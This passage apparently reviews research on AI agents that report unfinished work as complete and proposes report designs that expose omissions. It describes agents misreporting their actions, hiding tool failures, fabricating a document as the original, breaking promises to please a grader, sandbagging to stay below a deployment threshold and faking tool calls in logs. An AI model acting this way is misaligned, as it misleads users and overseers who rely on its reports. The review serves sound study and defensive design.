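Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often overall, but a growing share of their objections were about agents' inaccurate accounts. This increase may reflect the growing share of command-line sessions in the data rather than a decline in agents' honesty. Inaccurate accounts were more common in those sessions (27% of episodes) than in code editors (20%), and the increase within each kind of session was not statistically significant.

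*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented its actions. It includes one user's account of discovering later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. Because the study relies on users' descriptions, it cannot count the users who never discovered the missing work.

The field studies also aren't fully independent, because their data overlap. SWE-chat supplied all the sessions for two of them and more than a quarter of the sessions for Tang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from Tang's episodes. All three use sessions from developers willing to publish their work, who may not be typical.

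### Stopping early in other kinds of work

Agents also report unfinished work as complete in tasks other than programming. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents act on behalf of patients, 1,053 runs were incomplete. In 744 of them the agent ended the case with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Agents clearly claimed completion in 717 summaries, and 233 of those claims (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Some of these agents may not have known they had missed anything, because the most common problem was failing to discover how to reach the outcome. An agent with a list of 40 file names can more easily tell what it has left out.

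Search agents, which answer questions by looking things up on the web, have a similar problem. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave them 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three conditions. Suppose a question describes a singer in four ways. An agent might find a candidate, confirm the first description, assume the second is true, overlook a page that contradicts the third, never look into the fourth, and still give the singer's name as its answer. Other agents repeated searches that found nothing new and then stopped.

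Ko and colleagues call an answer under-verified if the agent's searches did not support every condition in the question. The most accurate agent in the test, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave under-verified answers to 52.1% of the questions, and the worst agent to 94.9%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, 19.1% of answers were correct but under-verified, so a user who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong.

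This test measures incomplete checking more than false reporting, because the agents only had to give an answer, not an account of their work. But a user who receives only an answer to a question with four conditions will assume that the answer meets all four.

Some agents may leave conditions unchecked because they lose track of them. Ko and colleagues tested this by adding a list of which conditions the evidence supported, updated after every search. For one agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b, the list cut under-verified answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, under-verified answers fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%, so losing track is probably not the whole explanation.

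## Whether asking or training agents to disclose changes what they disclose

The agents in OverclaimBench concealed most of their gaps even though the prompts asked how they had scoped the review. Researchers have also tried giving agents blunter instructions, requiring them to fill in a form with a space for unfinished work, and changing what they are rewarded for in training, with mixed results.

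### Adding a sentence about honesty

Huang and colleagues (2026) built eight scenarios to measure what they call "insecure reporting", in which a report hides a flaw that would undermine an otherwise successful account. Adding "Be honest in your response." to the instruction substantially increased disclosure in most of the scenarios. Rocchia (2026) summarises these results and repeats part of the work in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*.

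One scenario concerns missing data. The log shows an agent sending a query to a data tool and getting results, then sending a broader query that the tool accepts but never answers. The user then asks a question that only the broader query could settle. Suppose the first query covered complaints from London, the second covered the whole country, and the user wants to know the most common complaint nationwide. The right response is that the national figures have not arrived. GPT-5.5 never gave that response, but the added sentence changed how it presented the answer it did give:

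| GPT-5.5's answer | Ordinary instruction | With "Be honest in your response." |
|---|---|---|
| Used the old data and didn't mention the gap | 59% | 2% |
| Used the old data and mentioned the gap as a caveat | 41% | 98% |
| Said it could not answer yet | 0% | 0% |

Nearly every answer now mentioned the missing data, which is close to complete success at disclosure. But the answers still came from the wrong data, and a hurried reader may remember the answer and forget the caveat. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it identified the gap in every log they tested.

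### Telling agents to report problems

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested a more specific instruction. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. They counted a report as deceptive if it made a task look successful when the log showed that it had failed. An agent that guessed or invented data still counted as honest if it hinted that it had done so.

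Agents often concealed problems when nobody had told them to report any. On average, they did not mention a broken file reader in 62.5% of the tasks that involved one. When they had no tool for downloading a document, they did not say so 72% of the time, and in 22% of those tasks they wrote a fake version of the document and presented it as the original.

Guo and colleagues then took three of the models that had concealed problems most often and told them not to guess or simulate results, and to report any problem promptly. The table shows how often each model still concealed the problem.

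| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 77.5% | 30.0% |

The paper is inconsistent about which kinds of task these figures cover, but every model improved by at least 33 percentage points. The instruction told models both not to guess and to report problems, so the test can't show which of the two caused the improvement. Even the best of the three models still concealed a quarter of the problems it had been told to report.

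The required answer format affected concealment almost as much as the instruction did. Many of the tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, and an agent limited to those options has no permitted way to say that it couldn't open the file. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek's model, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

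Adding a second task also made some agents less likely to disclose a failure. DeepSeek's model omitted the download failure 70% of the time when the download was the only task and 90% of the time when a second task followed. For GLM-4.5, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. An agent with a second task has something else to report, so it can more easily omit a failure in the first.

### A form with a space for unfinished work

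If a rigid format can suppress disclosure, a format with a place for unfinished work might encourage it. Rocchia tested this on the missing-data scenario, using a form from disensor, a tool Rocchia wrote to record the disagreements that remain after one coding assistant reviews another's work. The form has a list of findings and a section for open matters, where the model must either list what is unresolved or declare that nothing is.

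Rocchia used 100 synthetic logs in which the second query never returned, and paired each with a matching log in which it did. GPT-5.6-sol read each log, answered the user's question and then filled in the form in the same response. For comparison, it also filled in a placebo form that had the list of findings but no section for open matters. Claude Opus judged whether each form mentioned the missing results.

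The full form mentioned the gap for 29 of the 100 incomplete logs, and the placebo form mentioned it for five. A second run gave 30 and six. Neither form mentioned a gap for any complete log. Rocchia published the test and the analysis plan before running the test. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But in 71 of the 100 full forms, the model declared that nothing remained open, much as companies have claimed full compliance while departing from a provision. The model could detect the gap when asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing. It answered yes for all 110 logs that had passed Rocchia's structural checks.

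The absence declaration was therefore weak evidence that a log had no gap. The model also made it for 99 of the 100 complete logs. If half of a user's logs had a gap like this one, reading the declaration would lower the chance of a gap only from 50% to about 42%. Forms that mentioned a gap were much more informative because they were never wrong.

Rocchia next examined the answers that came with the forms, and added the honesty sentence from Huang and colleagues for comparison.

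| What Rocchia added to the log | Answers that mentioned the gap, of 100 | Forms that mentioned the gap, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | No form |
| "Be honest in your response." | 91 | No form |
| Placebo form | 22 | 6 |
| Form with a section for open matters | 30 | 30 |

All 30 forms that mentioned the gap came with answers that also mentioned it. A user who had read the answer would have learned nothing more about the gap from the form. Five words about honesty had a far larger effect on the answer than an 8,500-character form.

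Rocchia had planned a stricter test than that last comparison, counting only answers in which the model said it could not answer because data was missing. On that test, the honesty sentence did better than the form in four logs and worse in none, which could easily be chance. Rocchia also rated a sample of answers by hand with the labels hidden, and agreed with the judge on only one of those four. Because the judge had failed an accuracy threshold set in advance, Rocchia claimed neither an effect nor the absence of one. The figures in the table are more reliable, because Rocchia and the judge agreed on whether the model had mentioned the gap at all in 46 of 48 answers.

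The experiment covers one model, on a low reasoning setting, in one scenario. Rocchia designed the form and was the only human rater. The full form was nine times as long as the placebo and described its fields in detail, so something other than the section for open matters may have caused the difference in their results. GPT-5.6-sol was also reporting on a log of work it had not done.

Timing may also matter. When the model reached the form, it had usually just written an answer that treated the data as complete, and that answer may have shaped what it wrote in the form. A form that the user requests separately afterwards might work better, but Rocchia did not test one.

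### How training can reward the appearance of success

Instructions and forms have to work against the habits a model acquired in training. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training might produce overclaims. The grader may be unable to tell a finished job from a convincing account of one, so it rewards both and may even mark down a report that admits a gap. Or the grader may be accurate, but the training tasks may be so easy that the agent always finishes them. "I reviewed every file" is then always true in training, so the agent never learns to stop writing it when it's false. Long jobs take a lot of effort to finish but little to report as finished.

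Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a version of the first explanation on small models. In one of their tasks, the model reads a program and calls it either correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, and a checker tests that input. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward without any check. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns its reward, *b*. Answering "buggy" earns *c*, but only if the input works, which happens with probability *p*. On average, the honest answer therefore pays better when

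*p* × *c* > *b*

One of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time before this training. If the rewards *b* and *c* were equal, it would do better by bluffing, and *c* would have to be at least 1.36 times *b* for honesty to earn as much reward. Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, and the rule predicted the results well. No run that began above this kind of threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing. Runs that began well below it usually did, although some that began just below it recovered because the model got better at the honest task.

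The rule leaves out the programs that are correct. Rewarding the answer "correct" on those programs also made the models more likely to give that answer for buggy ones, especially early in training. Similarly, if training rewards an agent for reporting "I reviewed every file" on short jobs, where it is true, the agent may become more likely to write it on long ones.

A developer can also reward honesty too generously. When the expected reward for exposing a bug was three times the reward for a bluff, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In the mathematics task, the model earned an unchecked reward for answering "I don't know". When that reward was too high, it stopped attempting problems it could usually solve. An agent that earns a reward for every admission of failure, true or not, might similarly learn to give up.

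Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this kind of pressure in a much larger model. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capability, with no safety training, then made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

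Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The table shows how often each copy used the tool anyway to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about what the grader would reward changed how often it kept its word by 16 percentage points in the early version and by 78 in the late version. A model like the late version would probably write reports that look complete if it expected graders to prefer them.

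The result is also mildly encouraging, because the late version kept its promise nine times in ten when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Rewarding disclosure could therefore work, at least while the model expects to be graded. However, OpenAI never released these versions, and the trend was not uniform. In further tests of coding style, the grader's influence rose clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence on the other two was mixed.

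### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

OpenAI had already tried to reward honesty directly. In training GPT-5, it included tasks that the model could not complete, and rewarded the model for admitting this. Some were coding jobs with an obstacle such as missing network access. In others, the developers had broken a tool or removed something the model needed, such as an image that the user was asking about. GPT-5's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its safety tests, gives the share of deceptive responses in similar situations:

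| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over the models' reasoning in a sample of real conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides this training, and the tests closely resemble the situations that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on. Guo and colleagues got more uneven results in their own tests. GPT-5 always reported that a document did not exist online but failed to mention a broken file reader 62.5% of the time. The training may have taught the model to admit certain kinds of failure without making it candid in general.

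Smyth and colleagues found that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This doesn't show that the training on impossible tasks failed, because although OpenAI released these models after introducing that training, they may not have received it. The situations also differ, since the GPT-5 training rewarded a model for admitting that it could not do something, whereas an agent in OverclaimBench could have opened every file and had to admit that it had not.

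OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports some progress in ordinary chat. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last response, and estimated that GPT-5.6-sol would misrepresent whether it had completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But the model still overstated what it had done in the company's own coding work. In one case it edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, when its script had only filled in the expected answer.

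### How a confession works

A confession lets a model admit a failure without losing the reward for its main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce them:

1. The model answers the user's request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message then asks the model for a confession about that answer.
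3. The model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer followed each of them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate grader scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessments are and how well it covers the uncertainties.
5. The training applies this score to the confession only, so it can't raise or lower the reward for the main answer.

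Suppose an agent reads 31 of 40 files, reports that it reviewed all 40, and the grader scoring the report believes it. Admitting the gap in the report might have reduced the agent's reward. In the confession, it can list the nine unread files, keep the reward for the misleading report and earn a second reward for the admission. The agent's loss from admitting an omission, *A* in the earlier model, is now negative.

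OpenAI's confession scheme does not discourage the original overclaim, which still earns its full reward. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, though they help only if a person or a program reads them.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up by members of the OpenAI team, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually an easier way for a model to earn the second reward than deceiving the second grader as well. In their example, a model faces a hard programming problem and has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of fooling the first grader, so cheating earns more on average. If a false confession would also fool the second grader half the time, the model does better by confessing truthfully as long as that grader accepts a true confession more than half the time. This condition is easy to meet,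 because the model can point to where it cheated and the grader only has to look there.

OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting. The task was to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the grader increasingly accepted these labels. The same grader also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training. By the end, the confessions disclosed nearly all of the wrong sentence lengths.

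### Results for different kinds of misbehaviour

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to make it cheat, break instructions, invent facts and scheme. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all responses, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so if it misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour.

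Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, the training made little difference, because even before it the model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective. Before training, it had more often said it was unsure.

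Results improved on most of the tests but seemed to get worse on one, which tested for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The model had learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it gave some wrong answers. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted that the answers were wrong but did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold.

A small independent reproduction trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on a similar word-count task. The model's confessions became more accurate over 100 training steps, although it met the required word counts in no more than about 10% of its answers. System prompts that pressured it to look successful did not make its confessions less honest. But when a prompt instructed it to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

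The reproduction only partly supports OpenAI's result. Its prompt told the model to print a word count after each sentence, so the model did not discover that trick. A word-counting program also scored the confessions, so the experiment could not test whether a weak grader is good enough for scoring them.

### Failures that the model does not know about

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors that the model did not recognise. This suggests that the model rarely hid mistakes on purpose, but an agent may still fail to disclose that it forgot a file, because it can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed.

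Checking first helps models avoid wrong confessions. The small reproduction also tested untrained models of several sizes, and most of their wrong confessions disappeared when they were told to number every word before confessing. An agent could likewise compare the list of 40 files with its own tool calls before it confesses, though on a very long run some of those calls may no longer be in its context.

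Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly about whatever the confession covers and still not raise a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Similarly, in the missing-data experiments, a direct question about missing results worked every time, while a general form usually failed. But users can ask directly only about the kinds of gaps they have already thought of.

### A grader with predictable blind spots

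The case for confessions depends on what kind of mistakes the grader makes. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a capable model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model may still do best by being honest if the grader's mistakes are random, but it may do better by exploiting those mistakes if it can predict when they will happen.

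Suppose a grader would catch a certain omission in only 1 of 1,000 confessions that hide it, but would misunderstand 1 in 20 honest accounts of it and mark them as inaccurate. A model that had learned this would score better by staying silent about the omission, or by confessing to something trivial instead. This problem affects subtle failures that are hard to explain, but not obvious cheating, which the model can easily prove.

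The confession researchers have replied that a model can rarely predict with certainty what the grader will miss, so admitting the problem is usually safer. They are also exploring ways to give the grader more computing time than the model and to penalise hidden problems heavily. These measures should help, but a more capable model might still learn the grader's weaknesses.

The developer can check a confession about unread files against the log. This avoids most of the problem of a predictable grader, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the confession is. Such a grader could do more damage when the log doesn't show whether a claim is true.

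### Whether the honesty carries over

Training may make a model honest only in the kinds of task it practised on. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to train a model to be honest inside specially marked sections of its output, even if it lied elsewhere. No version they tried worked better than training the model to be more honest in general. That general training carried over to some extent, raising average honesty from 27% to 52% in five settings unlike the training data. One of the researchers concluded that such training helps only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied.

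OpenAI's training may have made GPT-5 Thinking more thorough without making it more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before this training, and when the team examined its failures at that stage, they found no deliberate omissions. A more thorough model would still help a user who wants to know about nine unread files. But a developer who hopes confessions will expose deliberate deception needs evidence that they work on a model that would otherwise lie.

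OpenAI replies in part that it can scale up the method. The grader does not need to know the right answer, so Barak and colleagues propose adding confessions to all of a model's ordinary training tasks instead of to a special set of honesty tests. Those tasks would presumably include long jobs in which the agent cuts corners. OpenAI calls its results so far a proof of concept, from experiments that used relatively little computation and data.

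Training confessions could also change the model's ordinary work, because both use the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an alternative that trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch off while the model does its main task. Training the adapter then can't affect the main answers. A weak grader is still a problem, because somebody has to judge whether the reports are true.

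### Disclosing a gap and giving the real reason

These experiments mostly measure whether a model mentions a problem, and rarely whether it gives the true cause. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the cause was an obstacle the researchers created, such as a broken tool, so an agent that reported the problem had usually explained it too. Rocchia's judge checked only whether the model mentioned the missing results. An agent that skipped nine files for no reason could list all nine, invent an explanation for each and still pass such a test.

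The sandbagging result shows that a model can disclose its wrong answers without disclosing why it gave them. Barak and colleagues also compared how well a monitor, an automated checker that looks for particular behaviour, did with confessions and with the models' written reasoning. In some tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, it did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped.

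Models' written reasoning is also incomplete. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 chose actions aimed at pleasing the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%. In some cases, the model therefore acted on what it thought the grader wanted without mentioning the grader.

Training a model to give true reasons is harder than training it to disclose gaps, because a grader can seldom tell from the log which reasons to reward. If the grader rewards explanations that sound convincing, the model will learn to produce them, and "I have no record of why" will score badly even when it is the only accurate answer.

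To investigate, a developer could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method and train two copies of an agent on documents that describe different graders, one that counts unread files and one that judges only how complete the report looks. Both copies would review the same 40 files. Suppose each says it skipped certain files because they were low-risk, but the copy that expects unread files to be counted skips far fewer. Differences in risk can't explain the gap because the files are the same, so the expected grading must have influenced what the copies skipped, and neither explanation mentions it.

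## Designing an agent report that explains omissions

Company boards and AI agents share a weakness. When nobody is likely to check, both often claim full compliance or write something vague. British companies' explanations also grew longer over the years without becoming more specific, so simply asking an agent to write more is unlikely to help. But agents differ from boards in ways that affect how a report should work:

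| Feature | Company board | Agent | What follows for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the work | Minutes that shareholders don't see | A log of every tool call | Software can find many omissions itself |
| Cost of writing | Hours of directors' and lawyers' time | Almost nothing | Length is no sign of effort |
| Authorship | Each board writes its own | One model may write thousands | A bad habit appears everywhere, but so does a correction |
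| Frequency | Once a year | Many times a day | Readers have to ration their attention |
| Reader | Shareholders and analysts | A user, or another model | Some parts should be checkable by a program |

Researchers have tested some of the design choices below, though often on problems other than skipped work. The rest are inferences from the evidence on companies, doctors and agents.

### Let software list the omissions

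An agent should not be able to declare its own list of omissions empty. In Rocchia's first run, 69 of the 71 forms that wrongly declared that nothing was open passed the tool's automatic rule checks. Rocchia recommends checking such a declaration against the log or labelling it as the agent's own claim.

For the billing program, the software around the agent could build the list itself:

1. Before the run, it saves the names of the 40 files that the user wants reviewed.
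2. During the run, it notes each file whose text appears in a tool result, whether the main agent or a subagent opened it.
3. At the end, it removes those files from the original list, which leaves nine names.
4. It prints the nine names at the top of the report, in a part that the agent can't edit. If no names are left, the software prints "none".

Smyth and colleagues tested this measurement by computing coverage for 1,140 runs, adding the subagents' records to the main agent's log. The claim that users would find more flaws with the list in front of them is an inference.

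People leave gaps in their reports too, and software can fill some of them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored how fully researchers had described their own tests of AI models. None of the eight papers about agents gave the cost of running the model. The audit, scored by one person, found missing details but no false statements. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi concluded that testing software should record these details automatically, and wrote two additions of about 30 lines each that save a record after every run. Agents make false claims as well as omissions, but a record they can't edit would help with both.

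### Show the agent the list before it writes

The software should also put the list into the agent's context before the agent writes its report. The closest evidence comes from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026), a study of the text that tools print. It examined a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. One of the assistant's search tools returned at most 20 results and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)", even when 4,772 documents matched, so the agent could not know about the other 4,752.

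Jeffries wrote a second version of the tool's text that began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" and warned that the list was incomplete, but kept the search results the same. Three models then answered questions using one version or the other, in 1,200 runs covering four kinds of misleading text. The table shows how often they made claims that were false or that the evidence could not support. It excludes the cases Jeffries had used to adjust the grading.

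| What the incomplete text left out | Incomplete text | Repaired text |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a document the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many results it had cut off | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The wording also changed the verdicts of models that checked the answers. Jeffries wrote false answers and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. In the first three categories, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 checks with the incomplete text and rejected them in all 90 with the repaired text.

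These are large effects, but Jeffries chose cases in which the tools were known to mislead, and the agents could not run another search. Some of the repaired text also gave instructions as well as facts (for example, not to tell the user that a term was absent), so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the facts alone. Clear labels did little for the identifiers, and Jeffries recommends having software validate those instead.

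For the 40-file review, the software could print "31 of 40 files read, 9 not opened" and the nine names just before the agent writes its closing message. This may reduce overclaims, but that is an inference. Jeffries's agents lacked a fact they needed, whereas an agent that skips files usually has the file names and its own tool calls in its context but fails to compare them. The list would make that comparison and give the agent a chance to read the skipped files, which is usually better than explaining why it didn't.

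### What the agent adds

The agent then explains the important omissions using five fields:

| Field | What the agent writes | An entry to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why it did not read the file, or "no reason recorded" | "Not relevant to this review" |
| Alternative | What it did instead, if anything | "Appropriate steps taken" |
| Risk | What a flaw in the file could affect | "Low risk" |
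| Next step | What would close the gap, and who could do it | "Further review may be beneficial" |
| Evidence | The log entry or file that supports the cause | "See log" |

The first four fields overlap with the FRC's five criteria for companies, and the evidence field works like the links from claims to log entries described earlier. In the risk field, the agent states consequences rather than a verdict, because a confident verdict can steer a reader away from the problem, as happened in the simulated supply chain. The agent must be allowed to answer "No reason recorded" for files it forgot. These rules are inferences, and nobody has tested this template as a whole.

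The nearest tested practice is a ticket that an agent files when it can't finish a job. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) placed obstacles in software repair tasks, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Some agents could file a ticket to hand the task to a person. The ticket had fields for what was blocking the work, what evidence the agent had seen, what it had tried, why it needed outside help, what it wanted someone to do, and when work could resume.

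The ticket changed what agents did as well as what they wrote. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the share of runs that continued until they hit a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents without the ticket could already end a task and mark their work as unverified, so the improvement did not come simply from giving them an honest way to stop. But the ticket came with instructions to use it for lasting obstacles, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the ticket from the effect of the instructions.

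A model rated 3,149 of the tickets. Over 99% were rated as fully describing the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% were rated as giving an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and checked, which had no separate field on the ticket. Agents seem to supply the information a form explicitly lists and often leave out the rest, so a report template should list every kind of information the reader needs.

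Software can also fill in part of the form. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely filed tickets. Chen and colleagues added a program that checked tool outputs for signs of a lasting obstacle. When it found them, it reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a ticket that already listed the errors and attempted commands. Handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of the runs with a lasting obstacle. After a script removed the obstacle, the agent completed 21.8% of the repairs, compared with 7.6% without the program. In the 40-file review, software could copy "access denied" from the log into the cause field.

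The report should describe partly finished work just as precisely. Yang and colleagues suggest that, for each claim of success, the agent state the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. In their improved version of the message, the agent reports the successful test, names the stand-in, and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". They have not tested whether such wording changes what users decide.

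### Three reports on the same review

Suppose the agent reads 31 of the billing program's 40 files and finds two flaws. Of the nine it did not read, seven belong to a third-party tax library, one is encrypted, and the agent simply missed the last one. A silent report might read:

> I reviewed the billing program and found two flaws. The refund function does not check who is asking for the refund, and the export script writes full card numbers to a log file. Both need fixing before release.

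A formulaic report adds two sentences:

> Some files were deprioritised on a risk basis, in line with the overall aims of the review. No significant matters remain open.

The user now knows that the agent skipped something, but not how many files or which ones. The reason fails the swap test, and the last sentence is a false absence declaration.

A specific report describes the same two flaws and then accounts for the nine files:

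> Based on coverage computed from the log, I read 31 of 40 files and did not read the other 9. I skipped the 7 files in `vendor/taxlib` at step 12 because the project's dependency list names this folder as taxlib 4.2 (log entries 9 and 12), and I did no alternative check. The library calculates the tax on every invoice, and I have not reviewed any changes the company made to it, so the next step is to compare the folder with the published version. I tried to open `config/keys.enc` but couldn't because it is encrypted (log entry 47), so I read the code that loads it instead. The file may contain passwords that should have expired, and someone with the key should check it. The last unread file is `billing/refund_limits.py`. No log entry contains its text, no reason was recorded for the omission, and I did no alternative check. Judging by its name, it may control who can approve large refunds,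 so the next step is to read it.

The file with no recorded reason is the one to open first, because it probably handles refunds and the agent has already found a flaw in the refund function. If the template had required a reason, the agent might have written something like "configuration file, low risk", and the user could have skipped the file.

### How much a person can read

A person who oversees many agents could not read a full set of explanations for every job. Suppose 200 reports arrive each day, with six explanations in each, and every explanation takes 20 seconds to read:

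200 × 6 × 20 seconds = 24,000 seconds, or about 6.7 hours

That is nearly a full working day, with no time left to check anything. Limiting each report to one explanation would cut the total to 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. Each explanation would also have to be short, because a person reading 240 words a minute can read only 80 words in 20 seconds.

The software should list every omission by name, and the agent should explain only those that could change what the user does next. The user should set that threshold in advance, for example by requiring an explanation for any unread file that handles payments, passwords or permissions. If the agent could set it afterwards, it might classify every omission as unimportant. For routine omissions, a short standard label such as "access denied" is enough.

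This arrangement is an inference, based partly on hospitals where doctors faced so many alerts that most of the reasons they gave were uninformative. The right threshold will vary. For example, someone who receives one security review a week can easily read six explanations.

### Rewards and random checks

Users and training processes should not treat an accurate admission of a gap as worse than silence about it. The bluffing experiments with small models support this. But a finished job should still score higher than an admitted gap, or agents may learn to give up. In ten of Chen and colleagues' runs, agents with access to the ticket handed over the task without submitting a repair because of a temporary fault. The fault cleared after two failed calls, and the agents could have continued.

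A program can compare every report with its log, so people can spend their time on what can't be checked against the log, such as whether a stated reason is true. Suppose a reviewer picks ten of the day's 200 reports at random and spends six minutes on each, an hour in total. If 20 of the 200 contain a false reason and the reviewer always recognises one, the reviewer has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one that day and will almost certainly find one over a working week.

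Random checks are better at revealing a common problem than at deterring a single false claim. Each false reason has only a one in 20 chance of being discovered, so in the disclosure model the penalty for hiding something would have to be more than 20 times the loss from admitting it. The reviewer should also not rely on the automated checker that the developer uses in training. Yang and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for satisfying an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

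### When the same reason keeps appearing

If agents keep giving the same reason, the instruction may be at fault. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated refusals. An agent that declines to act chooses a category, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and the system passes the case to a person. A high refusal rate may then reveal missing tools or unclear policies. CHAP is a proposal, but the hospital group that fixed faulty alert rules after reading doctors' comments shows that the idea can work.

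A model's habits can also cause repetition. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reproduces two explanations from legal tasks in which the lead agent consulted none of the other agents available. In one, it wrote that they were specialists "with no role in this deliverable". In the other, it wrote that neither of the other agents had assigned the work or requested the memo. Both statements may have been true, but a lead agent could say the same about almost any task that comes directly from a user, and neither statement shows that the other agents had nothing useful to contribute.

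Software can flag repeated wording, but a person then has to look at a few of the cases. If the reason given for an omission is specific and true, the user should probably change the task. If the reason would fit any omission, the developer should look for a habit in the model.

### Ways the design could fail

The list of omissions is only as accurate as the log. Suppose an agent writes a script that searches all 40 files for passwords and prints only the total number of matches. The software will list all 40 files as unread because none of their text reached the model, even though the script searched them. The agent should be able to cite the script in the "alternative" field without removing the files from the list.

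Agents may also tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software should therefore keep the log where the agent can't write to it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for session records that others can verify. The format could help expose altered entries, but it would not reveal work that nobody recorded.

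Other tasks, such as judging whether the billing program is well designed, have no obvious items to count like the 40 file names. For these, the agent could turn the request into a list of requirements for the user to correct before the work begins. The agent's own plan is a poor substitute because an agent may state different plans in different places. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared agents' structured task lists with the plans they wrote in prose in 535 sessions. Agreement averaged only 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1.

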